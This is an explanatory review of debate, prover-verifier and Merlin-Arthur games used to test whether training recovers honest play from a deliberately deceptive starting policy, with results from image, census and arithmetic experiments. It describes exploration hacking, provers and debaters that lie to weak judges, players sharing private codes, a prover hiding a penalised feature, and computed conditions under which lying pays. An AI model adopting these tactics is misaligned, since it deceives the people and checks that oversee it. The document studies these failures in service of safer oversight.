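# Toy games with a known honest equilibrium as tests of recovery from a deceptive start

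## What a recovery test is and why it needs a game with a known solution

Debate and prover-verifier games are methods for training AI systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot check directly. In both, one or two strong players argue for an answer to a weaker judge, whose verdict sets the reward. The designers choose the rules so that a player does best by telling the truth, and they hope the reward will push the system towards honesty.

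Training that starts with a system that already lies may never reach an honest equilibrium, even if the game has one. An honest equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which the answers are true and no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

In a recovery test, the experimenter first installs a deceptive start, which is an initial policy that gives false or misleading answers on purpose. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a player uses to choose its moves. The experimenter then trains the policy in the game. The policy has recovered if training moves it to the honest equilibrium and keeps it there.

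### The two games

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the first game. Its rules fit in five steps:

1. Two agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer, possibly the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each maximises its own chance of winning.

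The agents choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a falsehood. In one of the paper's examples, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge may not have known either fact, but only has to weigh the final point in the exchange.

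Counting primes is a cleaner example. The judge cannot count all the primes up to a huge number x, so Alice states the total, along with the total for the lower half of the range. If the overall total is false, the count for at least one half is false too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat this until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. If Bob can tell which half is wrong each time, he can expose any false total but not a true one, so Alice's best opening is the truth.

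Many later versions give the two players different jobs. A prover proposes an answer and supports it, while a critic earns reward when the judge rejects that answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained language models this way with a weaker, frozen judge (one whose parameters stay fixed). The prover received reward r and the critic received 1 − r.

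The second game has only one strong player. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a prover sends a message to a weaker verifier, which then answers yes or no. The verifier earns reward for a correct answer, and the prover earns reward for a "yes", whatever the truth, so their interests conflict only when the true answer is no. Formally, the verifier minimises the average of −log p(y | x, z), where x is the problem, z the message, y the true label, and p the probability that the verifier gives to that label. The prover minimises the same expression with y replaced by "yes".

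In one of their tasks, the verifier must decide whether a small picture contains a plus sign of a certain colour. It can look at only part of the picture, so the prover sends it coordinates. After training, the prover sent the plus sign's position if there was one. Otherwise it sent the position of the most convincing patch, and the verifier looked there and rejected the claim that the picture contained the plus sign.

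Here the verifier learns alongside the prover, whereas the judge in a debate is often fixed. A learning verifier may improve, but it and the prover may also settle into a pattern where messages carry no information.

### Equilibria in a one-bit game

Anil and colleagues also studied a game small enough to illustrate all the definitions. The input x is a single bit, 0 or 1 with equal chance. The prover sees x and sends one token. It can send token 0 only when x = 0 and token 1 only when x = 1, so token 1 is proof of x = 1 that can't be forged. The prover can also send one of several blank tokens whatever the value of x. The verifier sees only the token and guesses x, and the prover wants the guess to be 1.

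A best response is the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. Suppose the verifier always guesses 1 when it sees token 1, never when it sees token 0, 30% of the time when it sees the first blank token, and 60% of the time when it sees the second. The prover's best response is to send token 1 when x = 1 and the second blank token when x = 0.

In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others. If u is a player's payoff, s\* its equilibrium strategy and t\* the strategies of everyone else, then u(s\*, t\*) ≥ u(s, t\*) for every alternative s. The one-bit game has an honest equilibrium in which the prover sends token 1 whenever it can and the verifier guesses 1 only when it receives that token. It also has a bad Nash equilibrium in which the prover always sends the same blank and the verifier ignores all tokens and guesses at random. Neither player can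 gain by changing strategy alone, because the verifier would ignore any proof the prover sent and the prover's tokens carry no information.

A leader-follower equilibrium, or Stackelberg equilibrium, removes the tie between those two outcomes by having one player move first. The leader commits to a strategy, anticipating the follower's best response. If the verifier leads, it can commit to accepting only token 1. The prover's best response is then to send token 1 when x = 1, so the verifier makes no mistakes and random guessing is no longer an equilibrium.

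If the order is reversed so that the prover leads, its best choice is to send nothing useful, because the verifier will make the best use of whatever it sends. If the prover's tokens reveal the bit, its loss is zero when x = 1 and unboundedly large when x = 0. If it always sends the same blank, the verifier can only guess, and the prover's loss is log 2, about 0.69, in both cases. The judge's side does not have to lead in every game, however. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analysed a debate game in which the prover leads and its opponent follows, and the equilibrium there is honest under certain assumptions.

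A verifier is complete if some prover can convince it whenever the true answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the true answer is no. A verifier that accepts only token 1 is both. One that always accepts is complete but not sound, and one that always rejects is sound but not complete. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapt these terms to debate, where the prover faces an opponent. Completeness then means that an honest prover can win against any opponent, and soundness means that some opponent with comparable computing power can win on average against a dishonest prover.

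### Three claims in the 2018 debate paper

The case for debate begins with a conjecture by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, they hope, among other things, that honest play is the equilibrium, in the sense that every Nash equilibrium has both agents trying to tell the truth. They also hope that gradient training, for instance by self-play, can find an approximate equilibrium, and that training is stable once it gets there.

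Most of the theory concerns the first claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every approximate prover-leading equilibrium of their game, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error parameter. They assume that the prover can answer the subquestions it divides a problem into, and that its argument tolerates small errors in those answers. This is a strong result about where the equilibrium lies, but for training they assume a method that converges to such equilibria.

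The game Matching Pennies shows how much the first two claims can differ. Each of two players shows heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal chances. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studied a broad family of learning rules that includes a form of gradient descent. In games like this one, the players circle the equilibrium without settling, and almost every path repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point. Only the average of play over time converges, so the policy at the end of training may be far from equilibrium when it is deployed.

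Their analysis is more favourable to honesty than the example suggests. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, play moves towards the actions that some equilibrium uses. If no equilibrium uses a lie, lies should die out even while the rest of play keeps cycling. But the result applies to an idealised learner that adjusts continuously and takes account of every action's payoff, including the payoffs of actions it rarely tries. A neural network learning from sampled games doesn't have that information.

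*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that in some games no learning dynamics converge to the Nash equilibria. The proof uses a game with unusual ties between payoffs and a demanding definition of convergence, and Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that it needs both. They add that, after seven decades of search, no one knows a rule that players can compute efficiently at each step and that reaches a Nash equilibrium in all games from all starting points. Convergence results cover special classes of games, including two-player zero-sum games. Debate is in that class, but the prover-verifier game is not, because its players share an interest whenever the true answer is yes.

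Learning is harder still when the players have to discover what convinces the judge. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier work mostly analysed the game for a judge whose behaviour the debaters already know. In their model, the debaters know only a set of possible judges and receive one verdict per question. The researchers construct cases in which opposed debaters cannot learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a constant number of mistakes. A winning honest strategy exists in these cases, so its existence does not guarantee that debaters will learn the right answers.

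Stability is a separate worry. Irving and colleagues describe how training might become unstable after both agents learn to be honest. With no lies left to refute, the agents forget how to refute them, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while. They knew of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably to optimal play. They also distinguish two reasons a debate system might be safe: the agents may stay honest throughout training, or the game may correct sudden large defections. A system that is safe only for the first reason is probably not stable under a large disturbance. A deceptive start deliberately applies such a disturbance, so it directly tests whether the game corrects large defections.

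This gap matters in practice for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists four key claims that a developer would have to defend. The first is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. It is a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the system makes few mistakes at such an equilibrium.

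They divide the first claim further, into three parts. First, efficient models that play the equilibrium must exist, which a proof could establish. Second, training must have converged to a local equilibrium, and diminishing returns from further training are some evidence of this. Third, the local equilibrium must be an approximate global one, which is the part of the sketch with the least support. Gradient descent might stop in a local minimum, and they have no good evidence against this. A model might also avoid trying certain highly rewarded strategies so that training never reinforces them, which is known as exploration hacking. For example, a policy that lies, earns a decent reward and never tries the truth would look converged. They do not yet know how to guarantee that exploration hacking has not happened.

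### What a solved game makes measurable

Suppose a language model is deceptive before debate training and still deceptive afterward. The game's rules may reward its lies, in which case training worked but the rules were flawed. Or honesty may have earned more, but the model didn't learn it in training. These problems need different fixes, and an experimenter can hardly tell them apart without knowing the best honest strategy and the best lie.

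Both are computable in a toy game, as is the true answer to every question. For example, the one-bit verifier above accepts one blank token 30% of the time and another 60%. When x = 0, the prover's best lie is the available token with the highest acceptance probability, which succeeds 60% of the time. A prover that happens to use the first blank succeeds only 30% of the time, so its record understates by half how often the verifier can be fooled. The useful measure is exploitability, which is how much a player's opponents could gain by switching to their best response. Computing it in the one-bit game only requires checking a short list of tokens, whereas nobody can search every possible argument in natural language.

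Anil and colleagues give another reason to distrust ordinary scores. A verifier may reach high accuracy in training without checking any proof, by relying on an accidental pattern in the prover's messages that correlates with the true label. They therefore freeze the verifier and keep training the prover against it, or optimise the messages directly. This search can still miss a false proof that would fool the verifier, but in a solved game we can determine whether one exists.

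Evidence about honesty in these games comes in three kinds, which support different conclusions. The first kind, an equilibrium check, computes or searches for best play. Examples are the theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues and the 2018 image experiment, in which the experimenters assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie, and both chose moves by search, without learning. Such a check can show that honesty wins under best play, but not what players would learn from a given start.

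Training from a random start tests learning, but under favourable conditions. Irving and colleagues say self-play helps because a randomly initialised Alice only has to beat a random Bob, and the two then improve together. A random policy also gives some true answers by accident, which the reward can then reinforce. If training succeeds, the random start lies in the honest equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learning ends at that equilibrium, but a policy that has already learned to deceive may start outside that basin.

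Only training from a deceptive start tests recovery, and few such experiments are known. Kenton and colleagues ran a similar experiment with language models. They induced misalignment by prompting and reported that training incentives overrode it. A full test also has to continue after the first honest answers appear, because the cycle that Irving and colleagues feared begins only once both players are honest.

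## Image debates in which the judge sees only a few pixels

The first debate experiment was a game small enough for a computer to search for best play. Irving and two colleagues, then at OpenAI, used images from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The debaters see the whole image, but the judge sees only a few pixels. OpenAI describes the full image as a stand-in for information beyond human scale, and each revealed pixel as a stand-in for a point in a discussion.

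### The 2018 game

The researchers first trained the judge, a small convolutional network (a kind of neural network suited to images), to name the digit from six random nonzero pixels. It got 59.4% of test images right. A second judge, trained on four pixels, got 48.2% right.

They then froze the judge. To keep training it during the debates they would have needed the true label of every image, and debate is for questions whose true answers nobody has. Each game went like this:

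1. One player claims the true digit. The other, the liar, claims a wrong one.
2. They take turns revealing one nonzero pixel each, until the judge has six (or four).
3. The judge's network gives every digit a score. The player whose digit scores higher wins, and the other eight scores don't count.

Neither player can fake a pixel, so the liar has to mislead the judge with true evidence, such as strokes of a 4 that would also fit a 9.

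The players choose each move by Monte Carlo tree search. Before every move, the search plays out 10,000 possible continuations to the end of the game, and the frozen judge scores each result. The player then makes the move that the search tried most often. The players can query the judge directly on the test images, so the experiment checks the game's equilibrium by approximating best play, without the mistakes a trained player would make.

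With six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of images, compared with the judge's 59.4% accuracy on random pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 48.2%. The honest player's win rates depend heavily on precommitment, a rule that makes the liar name its digit before the first pixel and stick to it. In a version without this rule, the judge chose among all ten digits and the liar won if the judge chose any wrong one, so the liar could steer towards whichever wrong digit best fit the pixels.

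| Pixels | First to move | Honest player wins, no precommitment | Honest player wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Liar | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Honest player | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Liar | 81.5% | 90.4% |

Precommitment adds about 25 points with four pixels and 14 with six, averaged over who moves first. It also reduces the advantage of moving second from 14 points or more to about 3.

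The test of precommitment favored the liar. For each image, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies, and the liar won the image if any lie succeeded. Because search is noisy, this gave the liar nine chances of a lucky result, so the researchers averaged three games for each lie to reduce the noise. Without the averaging, the honest player's win rate falls slightly, to 87.7% with six pixels and 83.8% with four.

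The lies that still succeeded mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the nonzero-pixel rule is the cause. The best evidence that a digit is not an 8 is a black pixel where an 8 would have ink, and the honest player can't show one under this rule.

A lie wins on about 11% of images even when both players search hard. On those images lying earns more reward, so a debater that could choose its claim and had learned the game perfectly would lie. If a deceptive policy still lied on 11% of images after training, that alone would not show that training had failed.

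Some later image debates train their players instead of having them search. In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025), two agents learn by reinforcement which features of an image to present. One argues for an image classifier's top class and the other for its second choice. The debate is meant to explain the classifier, which may be wrong, so success in the debate is not evidence that true answers win.

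### A rebuilt game with a lone consultant

The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels, which left open whether one player choosing the pixels would have helped the judge just as much as two. A 2026 rebuild of the game tested this by adding a consultant, a lone prover that names a class and reveals the evidence that best supports it.

The rebuild also dropped the assigned roles. Nobody tells the prover to be honest or to lie, and it names whichever class will score best with the judge. The main measure, selection accuracy, is the share of images on which the prover names the true class, so it shows how often honesty is the best play. Judge accuracy is the share on which the class the judge scores highest is the true one.

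The experimenters divided each image into 36 cells, of which the judge sees four, so there are 58,905 possible selections. They used three sets of images: MNIST, FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object and animal). Each set came in a plain version and a "whitened" one. Whitening gives every class the same average image and the same correlations between pixels, so a linear classifier can do no better than chance, and only subtler structure distinguishes the classes.

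Four cells can carry nearly all the information the judge needs. On MNIST, a classifier that saw whole images was 99.24% accurate. The judge matched that accuracy when the experimenters picked the four cells that best supported the classifier's answer, but was 60.59% accurate with random cells. A good protocol could in principle close that gap.

The experimenters computed best play exactly for the frozen judge, which had trained on random cells. They used minimax, which works backwards from every possible final position and assumes that each player always makes its best move. In these debates the critic names no class and only tries to lower the judge's score for the prover's class. The table gives percentages. Its second column shows the judge's accuracy on four random cells, and the third shows its accuracy after averaging its probabilities over all 58,905 selections. The last two columns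 show selection accuracy at best play in debates with four alternating turns.

| Images | Random cells | Average over all selections | Consultant | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.59 | 93.53 | 90.44 | 95.30 |
| MNIST, whitened | 57.99 | 94.73 | 71.95 | 93.32 |
| FashionMNIST | 66.66 | 79.41 | 72.59 | 79.61 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.61 | 72.50 | 50.62 | 73.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.30 | 49.09 | 40.86 | 47.83 |
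| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.04 | 44.35 | 31.53 | 40.33 |

Debate beats the consultant on all six, by about 5 to 23 points. But it barely beats the plain average in the third column, which needs no clever players, and it does worse than that average on three of the six.

The experimenters then used quantilizers to vary how hard the players optimise. A quantilizer ranks its options and picks at random among the best k. With k = 1 it always takes the best option, and when k covers every option it acts at random. A quantilized consultant names the class that scores best on average over its top k selections of cells, then shows the judge one of those k at random. When k covers every selection, the consultant claims the class that the judge favours on average, which is the case shown in the third column.

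As the consultant optimised harder, its selection accuracy fell on all six image sets, by 3.1 points on plain MNIST and by as much as 22.8 on whitened MNIST. Debate stayed much closer to the average, ending between 4.0 points below it and 1.8 above. Even at the most favourable setting, with prover and critic equally strong, debate led the average by 2.9 points on whitened FashionMNIST, 1.9 on plain MNIST and less than one point on the other four.

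The experimenters conclude that the critic mostly keeps the prover away from rare selections that fool the judge. In theory, a critic should also let a weak judge settle questions it could not settle alone, but they found little sign of that here. Their result may depend on the use of images, because random cells of an image are informative. Random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it, so the plain average would be a much weaker baseline there.

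The fall in the consultant's accuracy suggests that a consultant trained against this frozen judge from a random start might look honest early on and become less honest as it got better at the game. An early measurement would then overstate how honest the game makes it.

### Judges that learn

A frozen judge trained only on random cells is not prepared for evidence that players choose. The rebuild therefore also trained judges on debates. At each step, the players found their best play against the current judge, and the judge then took one gradient step towards the true label. Exact minimax was too slow for this, so the players searched a sample of 1,296 possible plays per image in every protocol.

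Only the judge learns in this loop. The players have no parameters and recompute their best play after each step, so training is gradient descent on a single function, the judge's error under best play. Training can't cycle as it might with two learners in Matching Pennies, and the experimenters saw no instability. Because the players don't learn, the loop doesn't test recovery from a deceptive start. They drop a lie as soon as another claim scores better, whereas a network trained to lie would need further training to stop.

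The experimenters tried three rules for the critic: name no class, name one at the start (just after the prover), or name one at the end, after all the cells were visible. If the critic names a class, the prover's payoff is the judge's score for the prover's class minus its score for the critic's. The experimenters also compared judges that saw the prover's claim with judges that saw only the cells. All figures are percentages.

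| Protocol | MNIST, claim hidden: judge accuracy | MNIST, claim hidden: selection accuracy | MNIST, claim shown: selection accuracy | Whitened FashionMNIST, claim shown: selection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | 95.79 | not reported | 94.42 | 75.46 |
| Critic names no class, 2 turns | 92.30 | 92.60 | 93.37 | 75.36 |
| Critic names no class, 4 turns | 85.19 | 86.81 | 88.91 | 65.49 |
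| Critic names a class at the start, 2 turns | 58.41 | 93.80 | 94.02 | 76.23 |
| Critic names a class at the start, 4 turns | 58.55 | 88.62 | 88.29 | 67.50 |
| Critic names a class at the end, 2 turns | 87.83 | 88.08 | 94.05 | 75.50 |
| Critic names a class at the end, 4 turns | 81.35 | 84.61 | 88.78 | 66.75 |

No form of debate meaningfully beat the consultant once the judge had learned the game. Debate's largest lead in the table is 0.77 points, on whitened FashionMNIST. In a smaller search on CIFAR-10, two-turn debate led by about one point, which the experimenters estimate is not statistically significant. Four-turn debates did worse than two-turn debates almost everywhere, and the experimenters have no clear explanation.

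The two judge accuracies near 58% result from a flaw in one form of precommitment. When the critic must name a class at the start and the prover has already named a strong one, the critic's best choice is often the same class. The payoff is then zero whatever the players reveal, so neither has a reason to reveal anything useful. In the two-turn version, the prover's claim was right about 94% of the time, but the judge saw effectively random cells. Letting the critic wait until the end to name a class removes most of the problem.

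When the judge could see the claim, it learned to adopt it, and its accuracy matched the prover's selection accuracy almost exactly under every protocol. The judge must still have been giving lower scores to false claims that it could detect, because a judge that believed every claim equally would give the prover no reason to name the true class.

The rebuild's most important argument about recovery is that some lies are stable even though the judge trains on true labels. The judge is penalized for trusting a false claim whenever the visible cells could have exposed the lie, but with four cells and a small network, it can't check everything. Even the best judging policy within its capacity will score some false claims above the truth, and the prover will make those claims. The judge's gradient then has nothing left to correct.

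It is unclear how many lies survive for this reason. On whitened FashionMNIST, the best protocols reached about 76% accuracy, while a classifier with the whole image reached 97%. Some of that gap may come from limited search, since 1,296 plays cover only 2.2% of the consultant's options. In another set of runs on the same images, raising the consultant's search from 324 selections to 1,296 raised its selection accuracy from 73.6% to 76.6%. More search made the consultant more honest against a judge that learned, but less honest against the frozen judge. Some of the gap may also come from the judge settling on a suboptimal policy.

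The experimenters also tested a crude form of argument. They let the players attach one bit to each revealed cell. The bits had no fixed meaning, so any meaning had to emerge in training. On whitened FashionMNIST, two-turn debate reached a selection accuracy of 71.98% with the bits and 71.56% without them, and four-turn debate reached 63.77% with them and 63.84% without. The prover seems to have used its bits mostly to repeat its claim, which the judge could already see.

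One design failed. Its judge learned to output a single number, its confidence that the prover's claim was correct, which the players tried to raise or lower. Ten of the thirteen judges ended with provers that named the true class about 10% of the time, which is chance, and the best reached only 20.4%. Meanwhile, the judge's training loss fell steadily, probably because a judge can predict well by calling every claim false when nearly all claims are false. The prover then gains nothing by naming the true class. This resembles the bad equilibrium of the one-bit game.

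### Feature debate

Truth usually wins in pixel games on certain pictures, but the results don't identify which properties of a question favour truth. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this with a mathematical model called feature debate, based on the MNIST game. A world is a list of features w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. The question asks for the value of some function f(w), also between 0 and 1. The debaters give answers a₁ and a₂, then take turns truthfully revealing features until each has revealed N.

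The judge uses the frequency of each possible world to compute f̂, the expected value of f given the revealed features. It does not account for how the debaters chose those features, much like the 2018 judge, which had trained on random pixels. The first debater's payoff is |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|, and the second debater's is the negative of that, so a debater gains by giving an answer closer to f̂ than the opponent's.

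If f depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them without help. The judge then ends up with f̂ = f(w) whatever the other debater does, so the true answer is the only optimal one.

An honest debater can lose badly when the debate is too short. Suppose every feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the question is whether the first ten features are all 1. Suppose also that they are, so the true answer is 1. If N = 10, the honest debater reveals all ten and wins. If N = 6, it can reveal only six, and its opponent reveals irrelevant features. Four relevant features stay hidden, so the judge correctly puts the chance that all ten are 1 at (1/2)⁴ = 1/16, or about 6%. The optimal answer for both debaters is therefore 1/16, and a debater who insisted on the true answer would lose.

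In another example, f is 1 when an odd number of K features equal 1, and 0 otherwise. As long as one of the K features is hidden, the judge's belief stays at one half, because that feature could flip the answer. If K = N + 1, neither debater can reveal all of them alone, and the optimal answer is one half in every world, although the truth is always 0 or 1. If 1s are rare, however, each new 1 convinces the judge that no more remain, so the judge's belief swings between extremes and the last speaker wins.

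Kovařík and Carey also describe stalling, in which a dishonest debater reveals a feature that seems to refute the opponent's case, although another feature answers the objection. The honest debater must use a turn to reveal that second feature, or several turns if the answer has several parts. With enough such objections, the debate ends before the honest case is complete.

When the pieces of evidence are independent given the answer, each changes the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability the judge gives the true answer) by a fixed amount, and the order of speaking no longer matters. But truth can still lose, because short debates favour whichever side has the strongest individual points. Suppose the judge starts undecided, ten pieces of evidence worth 1 each favour the true answer, and two pieces worth 3 each favour the false one. The full evidence adds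 up to +4, which gives the true answer a probability of about 98%. In a debate with two turns each, the sides reveal +2 and −6, which leaves the judge at −4, or about 2%.

The model suggests that if the result changes a lot when the debaters swap order, the debate is probably not tracking the truth well. An experimenter can measure this change without knowing the truth. The MNIST figures fit this pattern. Without precommitment, swapping the order moved the honest player's win rate by 14 to 17 points. With precommitment, the order mattered much less and the honest player won far more often.

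Feature debate has no learners in it, but it can identify questions where the honest equilibrium doesn't exist, which a recovery test should avoid.

### Merlin-Arthur classifiers

Merlin-Arthur classifiers are a closely related image game in which every player can learn. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues named them after a type of proof system from complexity theory in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022). Arthur is a classifier that sees only a small part of an image. Merlin selects pixels to help Arthur name the right class, and Morgana selects pixels to make him name a wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which of them sent the pixels, and he may answer "Don't know!". *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) treats this game and debate as two versions of the prover-verifier game that differ in who sends messages to whom.

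Completeness is the probability that Arthur names the right class from Merlin's pixels, and soundness is the probability that Morgana's pixels don't fool him. Answering "Don't know!" counts towards soundness. Unlike a debate judge, Arthur must judge each selection without a reply from the other side.

Morgana's role is to stop Merlin and Arthur from cheating by sharing a private code. Suppose the classes are "boat" and "island", and every picture contains both sea and sky. Merlin could send sea for boats and sky for islands. Arthur would then classify perfectly, even though the pixels themselves would be no evidence of the class. Morgana can break the code by sending sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur should then stop trusting sea and sky, and Merlin should switch to features that distinguish the classes.

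That sequence describes recovery from a misleading start, but Wäldchen and colleagues offer it as an illustration. In their experiments, they compared players trained with Morgana to players trained without her. They did not first train Merlin and Arthur to share a code and then add Morgana.

The losses are simple. If A(c) is the probability that Arthur gives to the true class and A(0) the probability he gives to "Don't know!", then

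- on Merlin's pixels, the loss is −log A(c), which Arthur and Merlin both minimise
- on Morgana's pixels, the loss is −log(A(0) + A(c)), which Arthur minimises and Morgana maximises.

Arthur's total loss is (1 − γ) times the first loss plus γ times the second. The researchers set γ above 0.5 to prioritise soundness. In some runs Merlin and Morgana were optimisers that searched each image afresh, and in others they were neural networks that learned to select pixels. Arthur learned in every run, starting with ordinary training on full images. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) later applied the same scheme to concepts drawn from an image instead of raw pixels.

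The clearest comparison used the MNIST digits 1 to 5, with γ = 0.75 and ten runs per setting. Without Morgana, Arthur's error stayed low even when Merlin could send very few pixels, but those pixels carried little information about the digit, so Merlin and Arthur had learned a code. When Morgana was included and fooled Arthur less than 5% of the time, the researchers' measure of cheating fell to zero, even when Merlin could send few pixels. Arthur then made more errors when he had few pixels, as one would expect if he was relying on what the pixels showed.

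In a second experiment, Arthur predicted a person's sex from a single feature of their US census record, as a stand-in for a biased hiring system. Merlin incurred a penalty, β, for sending the feature "sex" itself, which created a direct incentive to hide it.

| Weight on soundness (γ) | Penalty (β) | What Merlin did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | Hid "sex" and signalled it by sending education for men and working hours for women |
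| 0.67 | 3.5 | Sent "sex" openly despite the penalty |
| 0.67 | 10 | Hid "sex", and Arthur's accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance |

So once Arthur had to resist Morgana, Merlin could deceive or be useful, but not both, except when the researchers put marital status and relationship back into the data. Merlin then hid "sex" under the large penalty and still achieved 71%, mostly by sending the relationship feature. That feature does indicate a person's sex, so it isn't a private code. The figures in this experiment come from the training epoch with the highest completeness among those with at least 90% soundness. They show that training reached a good state, but not that it stayed there, which recovery also requires.

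Wäldchen and colleagues also proved that high completeness and soundness limit how uninformative Merlin's pixels can be. Their measure is precision: take the feature Merlin sends for one image, pick another image that contains the same feature, and ask how often the two belong to the same class. If Arthur fails on Merlin's features with probability at most ε_c, and Morgana fools him with probability at most ε_s, then

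precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

Here α measures how well Morgana finds Merlin's features compared with Merlin, B is the imbalance between the two classes, and κ describes a possible quirk of the data. If α, B and κ are all 1 and both error rates are 5%, precision is at least 90%. The bound applies to the players at any point in training because it doesn't assume that they have reached an equilibrium.

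The bound's weak point is that κ can be large. For example, one class could have six pictures with a different fish in each, plus one picture with six fruits. The other class could have six pictures with one of those fruits in each, plus one picture with all six fish. Every fish appears once in each class, so Arthur can't infer the class from seeing a particular fish. Yet if Merlin sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, he fails on only two of the fourteen pictures. Completeness and soundness are both 6/7, but precision is 50%. κ is 6 in this example, and the bound guarantees only 36%. The researchers can't yet check whether a real dataset has a small κ. On MNIST, the bound always stayed below the precision they measured, which suggests that κ was not a serious problem there.

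They argue that debate is more exposed to private codes because its judge sees both players' evidence together. In their counterexample, each data point is a pair of numbers, such as (3, 4), and each number also appears in the same position in a pair from the opposite class, so one number alone reveals nothing about the class. Suppose Merlin always sends the smaller number, and Arthur always picks the largest pair that fits everything he has seen. For (3, 4), Merlin sends the 3, which also fits (3, 2), and Arthur correctly picks (3, 4). Nothing Morgana adds can mislead him. Arthur answers correctly by relying on a convention he shares with Merlin. If he had to judge each number separately, even the best strategy would fail a third of the time.

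Training was mostly stable when Merlin could send many pixels. When he could send only a few, no strategy was both complete and sound, and the players drifted between the two goals. The researchers expected training to be steadier with a separate selector network for each class, but it was much less stable.

Wäldchen and colleagues' most relevant finding for recovery is that once Arthur is sound, a Morgana network has nothing left to learn from, and its training diverges. If Arthur later becomes vulnerable again, the network needs time to adapt before it can exploit him. Irving and colleagues feared a similar kind of forgetting in debate. In some runs, Wäldchen and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing a Merlin network with a Morgana that searched each image from scratch. This Morgana has no learned skill to lose, so it can find a new weakness in Arthur at once.

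## Arithmetic and graph tasks in which the best lie can be written down

Some arithmetic and graph problems allow a judge that follows a fixed rule, so a short calculation gives the best lie and its chance of success. In the image games, the best lie depends on the quirks of a trained judge, so researchers have to search for it.

### Bisection debate

In the prime-counting debate from Irving and colleagues, each turn halves the disputed range until the judge tests a single number. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes n halvings, and at each one the judge only checks that the prime counts for the two halves add up to the count for the whole. With n = 100, the judge checks 100 additions and does one primality test, while the best direct count that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2⁵⁰ (a quadrillion) steps.

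The same method can settle a dispute about a long simulation. Alice gives the state after all the steps and after half of them, Bob says which half contains the error, and they narrow it down to a single step. This works only if the simulation is deterministic.

Irving and colleagues also prove a more general result about PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. For every such problem, there is a fast judge under which best play gives the right answer. Like the prime-counting example, the theorem describes best play and involves no training, so it has no starting policy.

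A smaller sum shows what happens when the critic plays badly. The example and the resulting threshold are original calculations, not published results.

Take the numbers 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6, which add up to 31. A lying prover claims 32, and the debate goes like this:

1. The prover splits 32 into 9 for the first four numbers and 23 for the last four. The last four really add up to 22, so the critic names that half.
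2. The prover splits 23 into 14 for the first pair and 9 for the second. The second pair really adds up to 8, so the critic names it.
3. The prover splits 9 into 2 and 7, and the critic names the 7.
4. The judge looks at the last number, sees a 6, and rejects the claim.

The liar cannot avoid this, because if the claimed total is false, the claimed sum of at least one half must also be false, and a critic who knows the numbers can always name that half. An honest prover wins whichever halves the critic names, because every number at the bottom is correct.

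Now suppose the critic picks halves at random. The liar does best to keep the whole error in one half each time, as above, because spreading it would give the critic more false numbers to find. Only one of the eight numbers is then false, and the critic reaches it with probability ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8.

Whether lying pays depends on the rewards. Let a rejected answer earn 0, an accepted truth 1, and an accepted lie 1 + β, where β is the extra gain from deceiving the judge. If the critic catches lies with probability c, a lie earns (1 − c)(1 + β) on average, so lying pays when

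(1 − c)(1 + β) > 1, or equivalently c < β/(1 + β).

With c = 1/8, lying pays if β is above 1/7, or about 14%. Other critics give other thresholds:

| How the critic chooses | Catch rate | Lying pays if β is above |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the numbers | 1 | never pays |
| Picks the false half 90% of the time | 0.729 | 2.69 |
| Picks at random | 0.125 | 0.143 |
| Picks the left half 80% of the time, whatever the prover says | 0.008 | 0.008 |

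In the last row, the liar has learned the critic's habit and keeps the error on the right. A critic who doesn't know the numbers can't do better than choosing at random, because the liar can always put the error in the number the critic is least likely to reach.

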